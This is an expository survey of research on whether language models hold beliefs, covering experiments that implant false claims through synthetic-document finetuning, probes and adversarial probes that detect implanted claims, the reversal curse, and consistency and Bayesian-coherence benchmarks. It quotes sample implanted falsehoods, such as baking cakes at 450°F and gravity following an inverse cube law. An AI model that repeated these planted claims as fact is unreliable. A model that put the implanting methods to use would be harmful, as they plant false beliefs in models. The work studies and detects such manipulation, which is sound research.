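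When the researchers replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the description, models answered direct questions about as well but did much worse on the indirect tests. Slocum and colleagues conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the claim with its existing knowledge. But varied documents are also more likely to state the claim's consequences. A document about bakery safety might state that hotter ovens need thicker gloves, and the model could repeat this without inferring it, much as ChainEdit's program wrote each consequence into the weights. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by removing every document that mentions equipment or safety and then asking the model about the maintenance budget.

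The scoring can't separate them either, because a judge (another language model) decides whether each response fits the false world or the real one. In one published example, the false fact was a theory that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, and the researchers asked for the tuition revenue of graduate programmes combining psychology and finance. The document-trained model cited the theory as a reason for demand, then multiplied 14 programmes by 68 students by $64,350. None of these numbers depends on the theory, so a mere association between the topic and the theory could have produced this response. The oven question is a better test, since a model that reasons from the claim should give a higher estimate.

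### Holding on to the claim

The methods differed more when the researchers challenged the claims. In one test, they used a system prompt to tell the model that its recent finetuning had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find what was wrong with a text containing the claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

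Prompted models often abandoned the false claim, while document-trained models mostly kept it, except for some egregious claims. The model trained on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This inconsistency resembles Mandelbaum's account of a person who holds several copies of a belief, where an argument affects only some of the copies.

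Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims, including the one about cakes, in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They prompted it to look for contradictions and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. One trace included the common advice to use 350°F, but the model still chose 450°F. Qwen3-32B may never have learned to use its reasoning to question claims it treats as true, so this result is weak evidence that the implanted claims would survive competent scrutiny.

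The document-trained models don't seem to be merely pretending. A model instructed to pretend a claim was true answered direct questions in line with it, but largely gave it up when told to scrutinise its reasoning. The researchers also devised situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. For subtle claims and for events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often in these situations than the document-trained one.

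### Why a reversed probe is not enough

To read the models' truth representations, Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe at layer 35 on 200 true and false statements about categories, such as whether an airline is a company. They applied it to 40 two-choice questions about each implanted claim and counted a reversal only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. For the cake claim, the probe had to classify "450°F" as true and "350°F" as false.

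By this measure, prompting did about as well as document training, since both reversed the probe's output on most claims other than the egregious ones. But the prompted models were the ones that abandoned the false claims when challenged. A researcher using only the probe would have concluded that a few paragraphs of prompt had changed the model's beliefs as much as 20 million tokens of training.

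The most likely explanation is that the probe partly detects which answer is expected in the context. It was trained on the assistant's answers to multiple-choice questions, where the true answer is always also the expected one. Jayabahu's ally trials had the same flaw. The probe's sensitivity to the expected answer would also explain why its readings fell more for prompted models than for document-trained ones when Slocum and colleagues added the warning about false finetuning and applied it again.

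However, a model that gives up a claim under challenge may still have accepted it before. Someone whose only evidence for 450°F is an unsupported note should drop the idea on hearing that the note may be wrong. A state that responds to a retraction in this way is more like a proposition than one that doesn't. The depth of a belief, in Slocum and colleagues' sense, therefore differs from its responsiveness to reasons.

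### Probes that have seen other implanted falsehoods

A standard probe learns from ordinary facts, so it may miss a difference between those and implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues therefore looked for any direction that separates the two, a method they call adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a linear probe on the other 59 to tell true statements from false ones, then tested it on the one left out.

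Suppose each activation has two numbers. A standard probe reads the first, and implanting a false claim may leave a trace in the second.

| Statement | Activation | Standard probe (1, 0) | Adversarial probe (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary true statement | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary false statement | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Implanted false claim with a trace | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Implanted false claim without a trace | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

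The standard probe classifies both implanted claims as true. The adversarial probe detects the claim whose activation retains a trace of the implanting, but no linear probe could detect the one whose activation matches that of a true statement.

In the experiment, the adversarial probes detected most implanted falsehoods. The exceptions were claims about events that the model had been taught through documents. The probes missed all of those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The three earlier ones are more impressive because the model had to override what it had learned. It had learned nothing that contradicted the claims about later events, so the probes would miss them even if the model had simply learned them like any other news.

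A model may believe a claim that a probe can detect, just as a person may remember which facts came from one eccentric book and still believe them. The researchers included implanted *true* claims in the training data to stop the probes from simply detecting recent synthetic text. When they left those claims out, the probes detected more of the false pre-cutoff events, so document training does leave traces unrelated to truth.

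They also broke one adversarial probe down into features using a sparse autoencoder. Some features responded to false statements, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to words for what is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text, presumably because the claims were surprising to the model that wrote them. A probe could detect this difference in wording even if the trained model fully accepted the claims. The features for hypothetical scenarios are stronger evidence against acceptance, since a model that represents 450°F as a "what if" hasn't accepted it. The comparison used a smaller model with 40 claims implanted at once, so it isn't direct evidence about the 70B models in the behavioural tests.

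### A model that accepts whatever its prompt states

Document training needs a separate run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would treat any claim in a special part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They generated documents about thousands of false claims. Each training example put a claim inside a tag labelled "facts" and followed it with a document that assumed the claim was true. They then filled the tag with claims that were not in the training data and asked the model questions.

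Their belief rate is the share of responses that act on the claim without citing the tag or the prompt in either the answer or the model's reasoning. On simple questions, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. On questions about consequences and on Fermi estimates, the model came close to models trained on documents about each claim separately, except for events after the cutoff. But when a user said twice that reliable sources contradicted the claim, it kept the claim less often than the document-trained models did, though more often than an ordinary prompted model.

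Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations in the middle layers into words the model is inclined to produce. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model answered. These words appeared strongly when the original model processed a false claim, but in the newly trained model, they appeared about as strongly for false claims in the tag as for true ones. This makes concealed disbelief less likely, though the model could still represent disbelief in some other way.

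The belief rate is harder to interpret. A further round of training rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag. This raised the rate on several tests, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the model may only have learned not to mention its source. The larger Qwen3.6-27B, which didn't have this extra training, acted on about 90% of new claims, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt, so it was mostly following the tag. Some questions also invite role-play. One published example asks how many years separated the founding of Facebook from the creation of Python "based on this account". The model reasoned from "the given account", and the judge still counted the response as belief.

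They also found that models trained on documents about a single claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river. The tag-trained model kept most of this ability. Some of what looks like belief in one claim after document training might therefore be a general tendency to treat fiction as fact. The Jacobian lens results suggest that this is not the whole explanation, because a document-trained model still represented false claims as false unless it had been trained on them.

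### Facts that models learn in one direction

The documents in these experiments could state a claim in many different ways. A simpler test of whether learning follows logic is to state a fact in one direction and ask for it in the other. A model that learns that Daphne Barrington, an invented person, directed *A Journey through Time* should be able to say who directed *A Journey through Time*. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models often can't, and named this failure the reversal curse.

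Models trained with standard next-word prediction still fail to infer the reverse of a fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on many facts in both directions, to teach them that the relations were reversible, and on other facts in one direction only. With next-word prediction, accuracy on the missing directions was near zero. It was much higher when training also hid words and made the model recover them from the text on both sides. On the invented celebrities, this method gave 86.4% accuracy for BERT, which was designed for such training, and a version adapted to next-word prediction gave 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B. Accuracy fell to zero if the training never made the model recover the name it would later have to supply.

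Even the successful models seemed to store each fact twice. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. They subtracted one from the other and trained a linear probe to tell whether such a difference came from a fact and its reverse or from two different facts. For Gemma, the probe couldn't tell reversed pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. For BERT, it mostly confused them with pairs of facts about the same person. We'd expect these results if the training had added a second link, but they don't rule out a shared representation that a linear probe can't detect.

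In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, without ever stating the reversed facts. A model with about a billion parameters then answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before.

A simplified version of their proof shows how such empty sentences can help. Suppose the model stores the strength of each link in a small table:

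| | Question names Alice | Question names Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Alice" | identity | reverse fact |
| Answer "Bob" | stated fact | identity |

Training favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is low when rows and columns repeat the same pattern. If training requires only the stated fact to be 1, the smallest table has zeros everywhere else, so the model doesn't learn the reverse. The identity sentences require the two identity entries to be 1 as well. If the reverse fact has strength x, between 0 and 1, the norm is then

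√(5 − 2x + x²),

which is 2.24 when x = 0 and 2 when x = 1. Training therefore fills in the reverse link. The proof also assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposite relations. Given that assumption, a preference for simple patterns does the work of a logical rule, which weakens the argument that next-word prediction can only store the links it has seen.

Reversal tests also need to account for the relation between the names. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B", and that a test that only swaps the names may reward a model for reversals that don't follow. A model that learns "Alice admires Bob" should recall that fact whichever name comes first in the question, without concluding that Bob admires Alice.

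The reversal curse suggests that models store links that run one way. It is sometimes taken as proof that they store associations, but an association based only on two names occurring together would work in both directions. The curse also concerns recall rather than judgement. Many people who can recite the alphabet hesitate over which letter comes before Q but would still recognise the right answer. After training a model on a fact in one direction, researchers could use a truth probe to compare the reversed sentence with versions that name the wrong person. If the right version scored higher, the model would represent the reversed fact even though it couldn't retrieve it.

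### Documents that come with a denial

A document's source and any warnings attached to it should affect how far a reader believes it. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Another version also listed which parts were false. These notices weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on other claims. Models still came to believe plausible claims when the documents were labelled as coming from "Makebelievistan".

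When the researchers asked the models whether documents with these notices were trustworthy, the models easily identified them as untrustworthy, but they didn't apply this when learning from the documents. In Han, Olson and Fazio's study, people's implicit attitudes were similarly unaffected by corrections. The models' failure to use the notices in training is good evidence that training is partly associative, but weaker evidence about the structure of what they learned, because associative learning can still produce a proposition.

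A different kind of warning did work. The researchers trained models on chats in which a system prompt gave the false description and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed this prompt, the models no longer endorsed the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary beliefs. A simpler possibility is that the model could already pretend when told to, so the training had little to change. The same instruction was less effective when placed at the top of ordinary documents.

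In a small independent experiment, the LessWrong user gabeorosan also found that flatly stating that a document is false does little to stop a finetuned model from believing it. But belief fell significantly when the text attributed the document to a known fiction author or had a credible expert deny it. These cues may work because they resemble what models have seen in ordinary text. If so, the problem may be that models don't connect an unfamiliar kind of notice with the text below it, rather than that they can't process negation. Scientific retractions raise a similar problem because they are often separate from the papers they correct. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeats a scientific claim despite later corrections.

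When Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous experts and institutions, invented ones or none, the implanted beliefs were also about equally strong. Prior plausibility mattered much more. On most tests, the probability the model gave the false answer before training on the documents accounted for around 60% of the variation between claims. By Bayes' rule, evidence that multiplies the odds of a claim by 1,000 would raise a probability of 10% to 99%, but would raise one in a million only to 0.1%. The models' greater resistance to egregious claims is therefore consistent with updating on evidence. It is also consistent with learning by association, since strong existing associations should be harder to override than weak ones.

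### Is a stubborn claim a belief?

Slocum and colleagues treat resistance to argument as a sign of deep belief. By Mandelbaum's criterion, the same resistance is evidence against belief, because arguments can't change associations. A claim that survives every objection could be a well-supported belief, a stubborn one or no belief at all. Researchers can't tell these apart without knowing whether the objections were good.

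In at least one published debate, the argument against the implanted claim was weak. The claim was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections by 52% to 48% in 2022, when in fact 59% rejected it. The opposing model argued that such a narrow margin couldn't have had immediate legal effects, but a narrow majority is still a majority. The document-trained model was right not to be persuaded. The prompted model, whose belief was supposedly shallower, responded badly by conceding that its account was "problematic". Other tests used external facts that did contradict the implanted claims, and the document-trained models often explained the contradiction away with vague remarks about nuance, which looks more like a failure to update.

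Direct evidence had much more effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, document-trained models gave up many of their false claims. But for most types of claim, returning the false account to a model without document training misled it about as much as the true account had corrected the document-trained models. This suggests that an implanted claim is roughly as open to revision as genuine knowledge. It doesn't show that the models weigh evidence well, because they may adopt whatever detailed account they have just read.

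*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by telling models what sources of varying reliability had said. The correlation between a source's reliability and how far the models changed their answers was only 0.089, although the models' own ratings of the sources were moderately accurate (a correlation of 0.41). Larger and newer models were better at defending correct answers but no better at taking reliability into account. The models received each source's claims only through a user, which would justify some caution, but caution alone doesn't explain why newer models improved at one task and not the other.

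For the cake claim, a fairer test would vary the quality of the challenge while keeping its length and wording similar. A strong challenge might be that cakes baked at 450°F burned on the outside before the middle had set, while cakes from the same batter baked properly at 350°F. A weak one might be that 450 is an unattractive number. Researchers would apply both kinds of challenge to the implanted claim and to a true claim the model holds equally firmly, and track the model's answers and the readings of a frozen probe. If only the strong challenge lowered belief in 450°F, and a later report that the oven's thermometer had been faulty restored it, the model would be treating the claim as open to evidence.

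## Consistency benchmarks: do answers and probabilities change together?

Probing requires access to a model's activations, which the developers of the strongest models rarely give to outsiders. But anyone who can question a model can check whether its answers and stated probabilities are consistent. In the tests of edited facts, researchers changed a model's weights and then checked its answers in this way. Consistency benchmarks usually leave the weights unchanged and vary the questions or the evidence.

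### Early benchmarks

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, collected 2,612 rules connecting simple statements, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". They applied the rules to 85 animals and plants, which gave 12,525 statements labelled true or false. A rule applies if the model accepts its "if" part, and

consistency = 1 − (rules broken / rules that apply).

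This score means little without accuracy. A model that answered "yes" to everything would satisfy all 1,836 rules like the one about tails and break all 776 like the one about fish, so its consistency would be about 70% if every rule came up equally often. A model that nearly always answered "no" would break very few rules because very few would apply.

The model they used, Macaw, wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when the prompt first stated that swallows are not fish. Kassner and colleagues also added a separate program that stored Macaw's answers and changed the ones that conflicted. Suppose Macaw accepted "a swallow is a bird" with confidence 0.9 and "a swallow is a fish" with confidence 0.6. Rejecting the first answer carries a penalty of 0.9, rejecting the second carries a penalty of 0.6, and keeping both breaks a rule with a penalty of 1. The program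 would therefore reject "a swallow is a fish", which has the smallest penalty. Adding the program made the whole system more consistent and more accurate, but the program did the reasoning, as in ChainEdit, so the improvement isn't evidence about Macaw's own representations.

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models withdraw a conclusion when a new premise defeats it. In one example from its dataset, Belief-R, a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and she does have one, so the model should conclude that she will study late. A new premise then says that she will study late in the library if the library stays open, or, in another version, if she has textbooks to read. The premise about the library staying open suggests a further requirement, so the model should now answer that she may or may not study late. The one about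 textbooks only gives another possible reason for studying, so the conclusion should stand.

Of the 1,744 questions, 1,074 call for withdrawing the conclusion and 670 for keeping it. The roughly 30 models tested generally did badly at revising, and those that were better at withdrawing conclusions tended to be worse at keeping them. We would expect this trade-off if the models differed mainly in how readily they chose "may or may not" and less in how well they could tell a requirement from an alternative.

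The expected answers are debatable. In standard logic, the first two premises entail that she will study late, no further premise can undo that, and the question is about what "necessarily" follows. The expected answers match what most people chose in experiments by the psychologist Ruth Byrne, presumably because they took the sentence about the library as a hint that it might be closed. A model that keeps the conclusion may be reading the question more strictly. Probabilities suit such cases better because a hint can lower the probability of the conclusion without forcing the model to either keep or drop it.

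### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a claim H and evidence E, Bayes' rule is

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true.

Suppose a used car has a 0.2 probability of a faulty gearbox, so the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A warning light comes on, which is four times as likely if the gearbox is faulty as if it is sound. The odds rise to 0.25 × 4 = 1, a probability of 0.5. Then the car makes a grinding noise, which is also four times as likely with a faulty gearbox. The odds rise to 1 × 4 = 4, a probability of 0.8.

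The order of the evidence doesn't matter, even when the pieces differ in strength, because multiplication gives the same result either way. If a good service record halves the odds, seeing the light and then the record takes the probability from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.33. Seeing the record first takes it from 0.2 to 0.11 to 0.33.

The example assumes that the light and the noise are independent given the state of the gearbox, meaning that once we know whether the gearbox is faulty, seeing the light doesn't change the probability of the noise. A second light that only repeated the first would add no evidence, so the probability should stay at 0.5.

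### Bayes' rule in predicted text

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, checked whether models' text predictions follow this rule. In one example, the text ends "My favourite author is", and the model assigns probabilities to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare". The researchers then insert the evidence, "I prefer reading social observers", and measure how much the odds between the two names change. They also reverse the sentences to measure how likely the evidence is after each name. For names c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, the two changes to compare are

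expected = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)].

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between observed and expected changes across 6,460 comparisons. The table also gives the slope of observed against expected changes, which would be 1 for perfect updating, and how often the two changes were in the same direction. None of the models were instruction-tuned.

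| Model | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Across all the models tested, the BCC correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. Every model changed its odds too little, though scatter accounts for part of the shortfall. A slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The largest Qwen model had a slope of 0.48 and a correlation of 0.74, so its observed changes varied 0.48 / 0.74 = 0.65 times as much as the expected ones. Imran and colleagues suspect that the models changed their odds too little because the evidence sentences are much less likely than the names.

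The improvement with size is clear, but a purely associative system could pass this test perfectly. Suppose a model stored only how much more often each phrase and name occur together than chance would predict:

S(x, c) = log [P(x and c) / (P(x) × P(c))].

The expected and observed changes would then both equal S(x, c₁) − S(x, c₂), because S is the same whichever phrase comes first. The test therefore measures whether a link is equally strong in both directions. This is interesting because models often fail to reverse a fact they have learned, but a link can be symmetric without propositional structure. It is also unclear, as Imran and colleagues acknowledge, whether the probability of a name is a degree of belief. The text is about the tastes of an unnamed speaker, about whom the model has nothing to believe.

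### Weighing experimental results

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, which uses real evidence about disputed claims. The researchers gave models biological hypotheses, half of them true, such as that a certain drug lowers a certain gene's activity in a line of cancer cells. The models then read up to 16 published results about related drugs, genes or cells, and stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers measured changes in the stated probability in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds changed. A fourfold increase in the odds is about 6 decibans, and two independent fourfold increases add up to about 12.

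The models' probabilities rose on average after supporting results, fell after refuting ones and changed little after inconclusive ones. An association with the topic can't easily explain this, because supporting and refuting results both mention related drugs and genes. The models were worse at judging relevance. For example, they gave too little weight to results about other drugs that work the same way as the one in the hypothesis.

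To test for order effects, Igoe and colleagues placed one strongly supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among nine neutral ones. They subtracted the average stated belief for the three later positions from the belief when the result came first. In a separate test, they reversed a copy of a supporting result, for example by changing a rise in gene activity to an equal fall. They then compared the effect of showing both versions, averaged over both orders, with the sum of their separate effects.

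| Model | Effect of coming first (decibans) | Gap between joint and separate effects (decibans) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 4.16 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 |

The Ibis0 models are versions of Qwen3 that the researchers trained to predict whether such hypotheses are true. The classifier version outputs a probability directly instead of writing one. Its order effect is the largest in the table, but it would only move a probability of 0.5 to 0.56. The gaps in the last column are more serious. A gap of 7.54 decibans is the difference between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.85, while GPT-5.6-sol's gap is the difference between 0.5 and 0.515.

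Some gap may be reasonable, because separate effects should add up only if the results are independent given the hypothesis. If two records agree on every detail except the direction of the effect, one of them may be a mistake, so a careful reader might discount both. But this kind of dependence can't explain why the same model's gap fell from 7.54 to 2.87 when it reasoned first.

Coherence also didn't make the probabilities accurate. GPT-5.6-sol was the most coherent model, but its probabilities were not significantly better than always answering 50%. It did tend to give true hypotheses higher probabilities than false ones (AUROC 0.737). The Ibis0 classifier made the most accurate predictions overall, despite its large order effect.

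All the models overreacted to evidence, and without reasoning, Qwen3's probabilities changed about eight times as much as they should have. Imran and colleagues found that models update too little, but they used a different standard. They compared changes with the model's own estimates of how likely the evidence was, whereas Igoe and colleagues compared them with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. A model could therefore update less than its own estimates imply but more than the evidence warrants.

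### Coherence within and across conversations

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for anyone who accepts them at prices matching their own probabilities. For example, someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5 should be willing to pay $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and $0.50 for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. They would pay $1.10 in total and get back only $1. This can't happen if their probabilities obey the basic rules of probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of future events. One rule they tested is that a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than to score at least 90%.

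When Filbry and colleagues asked each question in a separate chat, the models violated the rules more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When related questions were in the same chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro violated the rules in 3 of 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. The researchers conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a persistent representation shared across conversations.

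The results are weaker evidence on both points than they seem. A tiny mismatch is enough for a Dutch book, such as probabilities of 0.61 and 0.40 for two opposites, and random variation between chats could produce that even if the model had a stable belief. Within one chat, the model's earlier answers are part of its input. After writing 0.6 for an event, it can write 0.4 for the opposite by subtracting from 1, whatever its activations represent about the event.

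Filbry and colleagues then tested updating with an invented world of protein classes. The prompt gave a prior probability for each of eight classes and described exactly how likely each experimental result was for each class. They also used a guessing game where the model had to identify an animal from yes-or-no questions. Here they compared the model's final probabilities with those Bayes' rule would give from its own judgements of how well each answer fitted each animal.

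Without reasoning, no model updated accurately in either setting. An ideal reasoner that chose its own questions or experiments finished by assigning the right answer a probability over 30 percentage points higher than the models did. With reasoning, newer models calculated the protein probabilities almost exactly, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions in the animal game. The remaining protein errors were arithmetic mistakes. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but made up the results. When it could run code, it wrote a real simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

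This is good evidence that models can use statements as premises in written reasoning. But the protein task supplies every number, so a model can solve it as a math problem without believing anything about proteins. The contrast between the two modes also suggests that much of the coherence comes from the written steps and didn't exist before the model began to answer. Training can also improve coherence without written steps. In Igoe and colleagues' study, it cut the gap between joint and separate effects from 7.54 to 0.94 decibans in a model that stated its probability immediately.

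### Repeating the same question

Evidence should change what someone believes about a question, but their own earlier answers to it normally shouldn't. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer a multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all the earlier answers in view. They tested the martingale property, which requires a model's expected future probabilities to equal its present ones. The probabilities may rise or fall in individual runs, as long as the changes average to zero.

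For example, suppose an urn holds seven blue balls and three red ones, and each time we draw a ball, we put it back with another of the same colour. The share of blue balls starts at 0.7. After one draw, it is 8/11 with probability 0.7 and 7/11 with probability 0.3, so its expected value is still 0.7.

The models did not have this property at first. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. Kim and colleagues reduced the drift by starting the list with answers the model had given when asked normally, and by finetuning the model to match its early predictions to its later ones. They suggest that the model has a coherent belief but can't reach it immediately.

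That interpretation seems too generous, because the urn, which has no beliefs, also satisfies the martingale property. A model's answers could settle down simply because it repeats them in proportion to how often they already appear. On a test of common sense, Llama was right on 78% of questions when asked once but only 50% when the researchers combined a long run of repeated answers. If the run revealed the model's real belief, accuracy should not have dropped so much. Asking for many answers to one question may also have affected the early answers by suggesting that they should vary.

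Reducing drift also didn't always improve calibration. On the same test, starting with five of the model's normal answers reduced the drift, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.127 to 0.197. Kim and colleagues point out that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian updating but doesn't guarantee that probabilities match the facts.

### Two measures of stability

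Some researchers measure how easily a model gives up a claim. Dies and colleagues used a framework called P-StaT to show that statements about invented things make models withdraw true ones. Researchers can use P-StaT to make the same change to a prompt or to a probe. With prompts about invented places, the median model withdrew 51–53% of the true statements about cities that it had accepted. With probes, withdrawal rates stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medical claims and 8% for word definitions.

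This doesn't show that the models' representations were more stable than their answers, because the probe version involves no change in the model. The researchers label the invented statements "true" and train a new probe on the same activations, so the model never reads the invented statements before a true one. The result shows whether the new probe's dividing line still leaves true statements on the true side. The statements that models withdrew were often ambiguous, obscure or technical. For example, a statement about Lima in the United States may refer to the city in Ohio, but most people would think first of Peru.

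A newer measure asks how a belief fares alongside everything else the model accepts. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that finds "Oslo is in Norway" and "Paris is in France" equally likely but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. They define the stability of a believed statement P as

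γ(P) = the share of statements x for which P(P | x) > t.

Here x ranges over the other statements the model does not reject, and t is the lowest probability of any statement the probe classifies as believed. If P stays above t given x for 80 of 100 such statements, its stability is 0.8.

A probe trained on sentences of the form "Given x, P" estimated the probability of P given x. Across 12 models, average stability was typically 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical claims. The probability of a statement on its own explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

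The estimate differs from ordinary conditional probability because the researchers use a logic in which "Given x, P" is neither true nor false when x is false. Suppose P has a probability of 0.9 and an unrelated x has a 0.2 probability of being false. The ordinary conditional probability stays at 0.9, but the probability that "Given x, P" is true falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Low stability may therefore reflect doubt about x, even when x has nothing to do with P, and no evidence could properly raise the score above that of P alone. An alternative estimate that corrects for this gave scores much closer to 1 but ranked statements similarly.

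The probe scores were almost never exactly coherent, with at most 0.21% of pairs satisfying every rule connecting P, x and "Given x, P". However, the typical distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities was small, at 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medical claims and 0.062 for word definitions. These distances look smaller because they average over nine numbers. They correspond to moving about 3, 11 and 13 percentage points from one category to another (such as from "true" to "false") for a single statement. By this standard, the scores for cities are close to coherent and the others are only roughly so. A yes-or-no test can hide this difference, since almost all of these pairs would fail a Dutch book test.

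To test whether stability predicts behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired statements that a model believed equally strongly and had a user challenge each one three times. Belief in the less stable statement shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and topic. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36, and the typical difference was only one to three percentage points. The relationship is therefore too weak to predict which individual beliefs a user could shift.

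### One belief behind words and actions

A belief should guide what someone does as well as what they say. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate chat, they asked whether the model would diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability captured everything the model relied on, knowing the model's decision as well would not help predict whether the patient actually had the condition.

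All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test. A model would fail if, for example, the patients it diagnosed had the condition more often than undiagnosed patients to whom it gave the same probability. Knowing the model's decision improved predictions of the patient's condition by an average of 5–6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

A model could fail even if a single belief lay behind both responses. Suppose its underlying estimate is 0.34 for one patient and 0.26 for another, but it writes 0.3 for both. Its decisions may still depend on the difference. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for this by treating every response as an imperfect sign of a hidden degree of belief, z. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that

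log [P(yes) / P(no)] = α + β × log [z / (1 − z)],

where β is positive, so that a stronger belief makes "yes" more likely. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. They then estimated z from some responses and used it to predict the others.

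For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly in 80–95% of comparisons and explained about 60–90% of the variation. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. In the most capable models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined, so asking such a model for its probability is a good way to measure z.

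The questions also described the same decision in different ways. A model might have to act if the probability exceeded 20%, accept a bet that wins four points or loses one, or treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. All three imply the same 20% threshold for someone who wants the best expected result. Weaker models often used a higher threshold when the choice was a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in this comparison, came closest to the correct thresholds, whatever the wording.

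One hidden number therefore explains both words and actions well in these settings, at least for strong models. But the number could reflect a simple association. If certain symptoms made a model associate a patient with illness, it might give higher probabilities and recommend more tests across all 16 questions. Smolin and Wilder didn't test whether the number, z, changed correctly with new evidence. The adjustment to different costs is harder to explain by association, because the right decision changes while the patient stays the same. This adjustment resembles the way a belief combines with a person's aims, which Levy considers a mark of real belief.

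### Stored beliefs and fresh calculations

A consistent answer may come from a belief the model already represented or from a calculation it carries out when asked. Many people can give the same answer to 17 × 24 every time without having memorised it. A model may likewise work out a probability from scratch in each conversation, and its answers will agree if its method is reliable.

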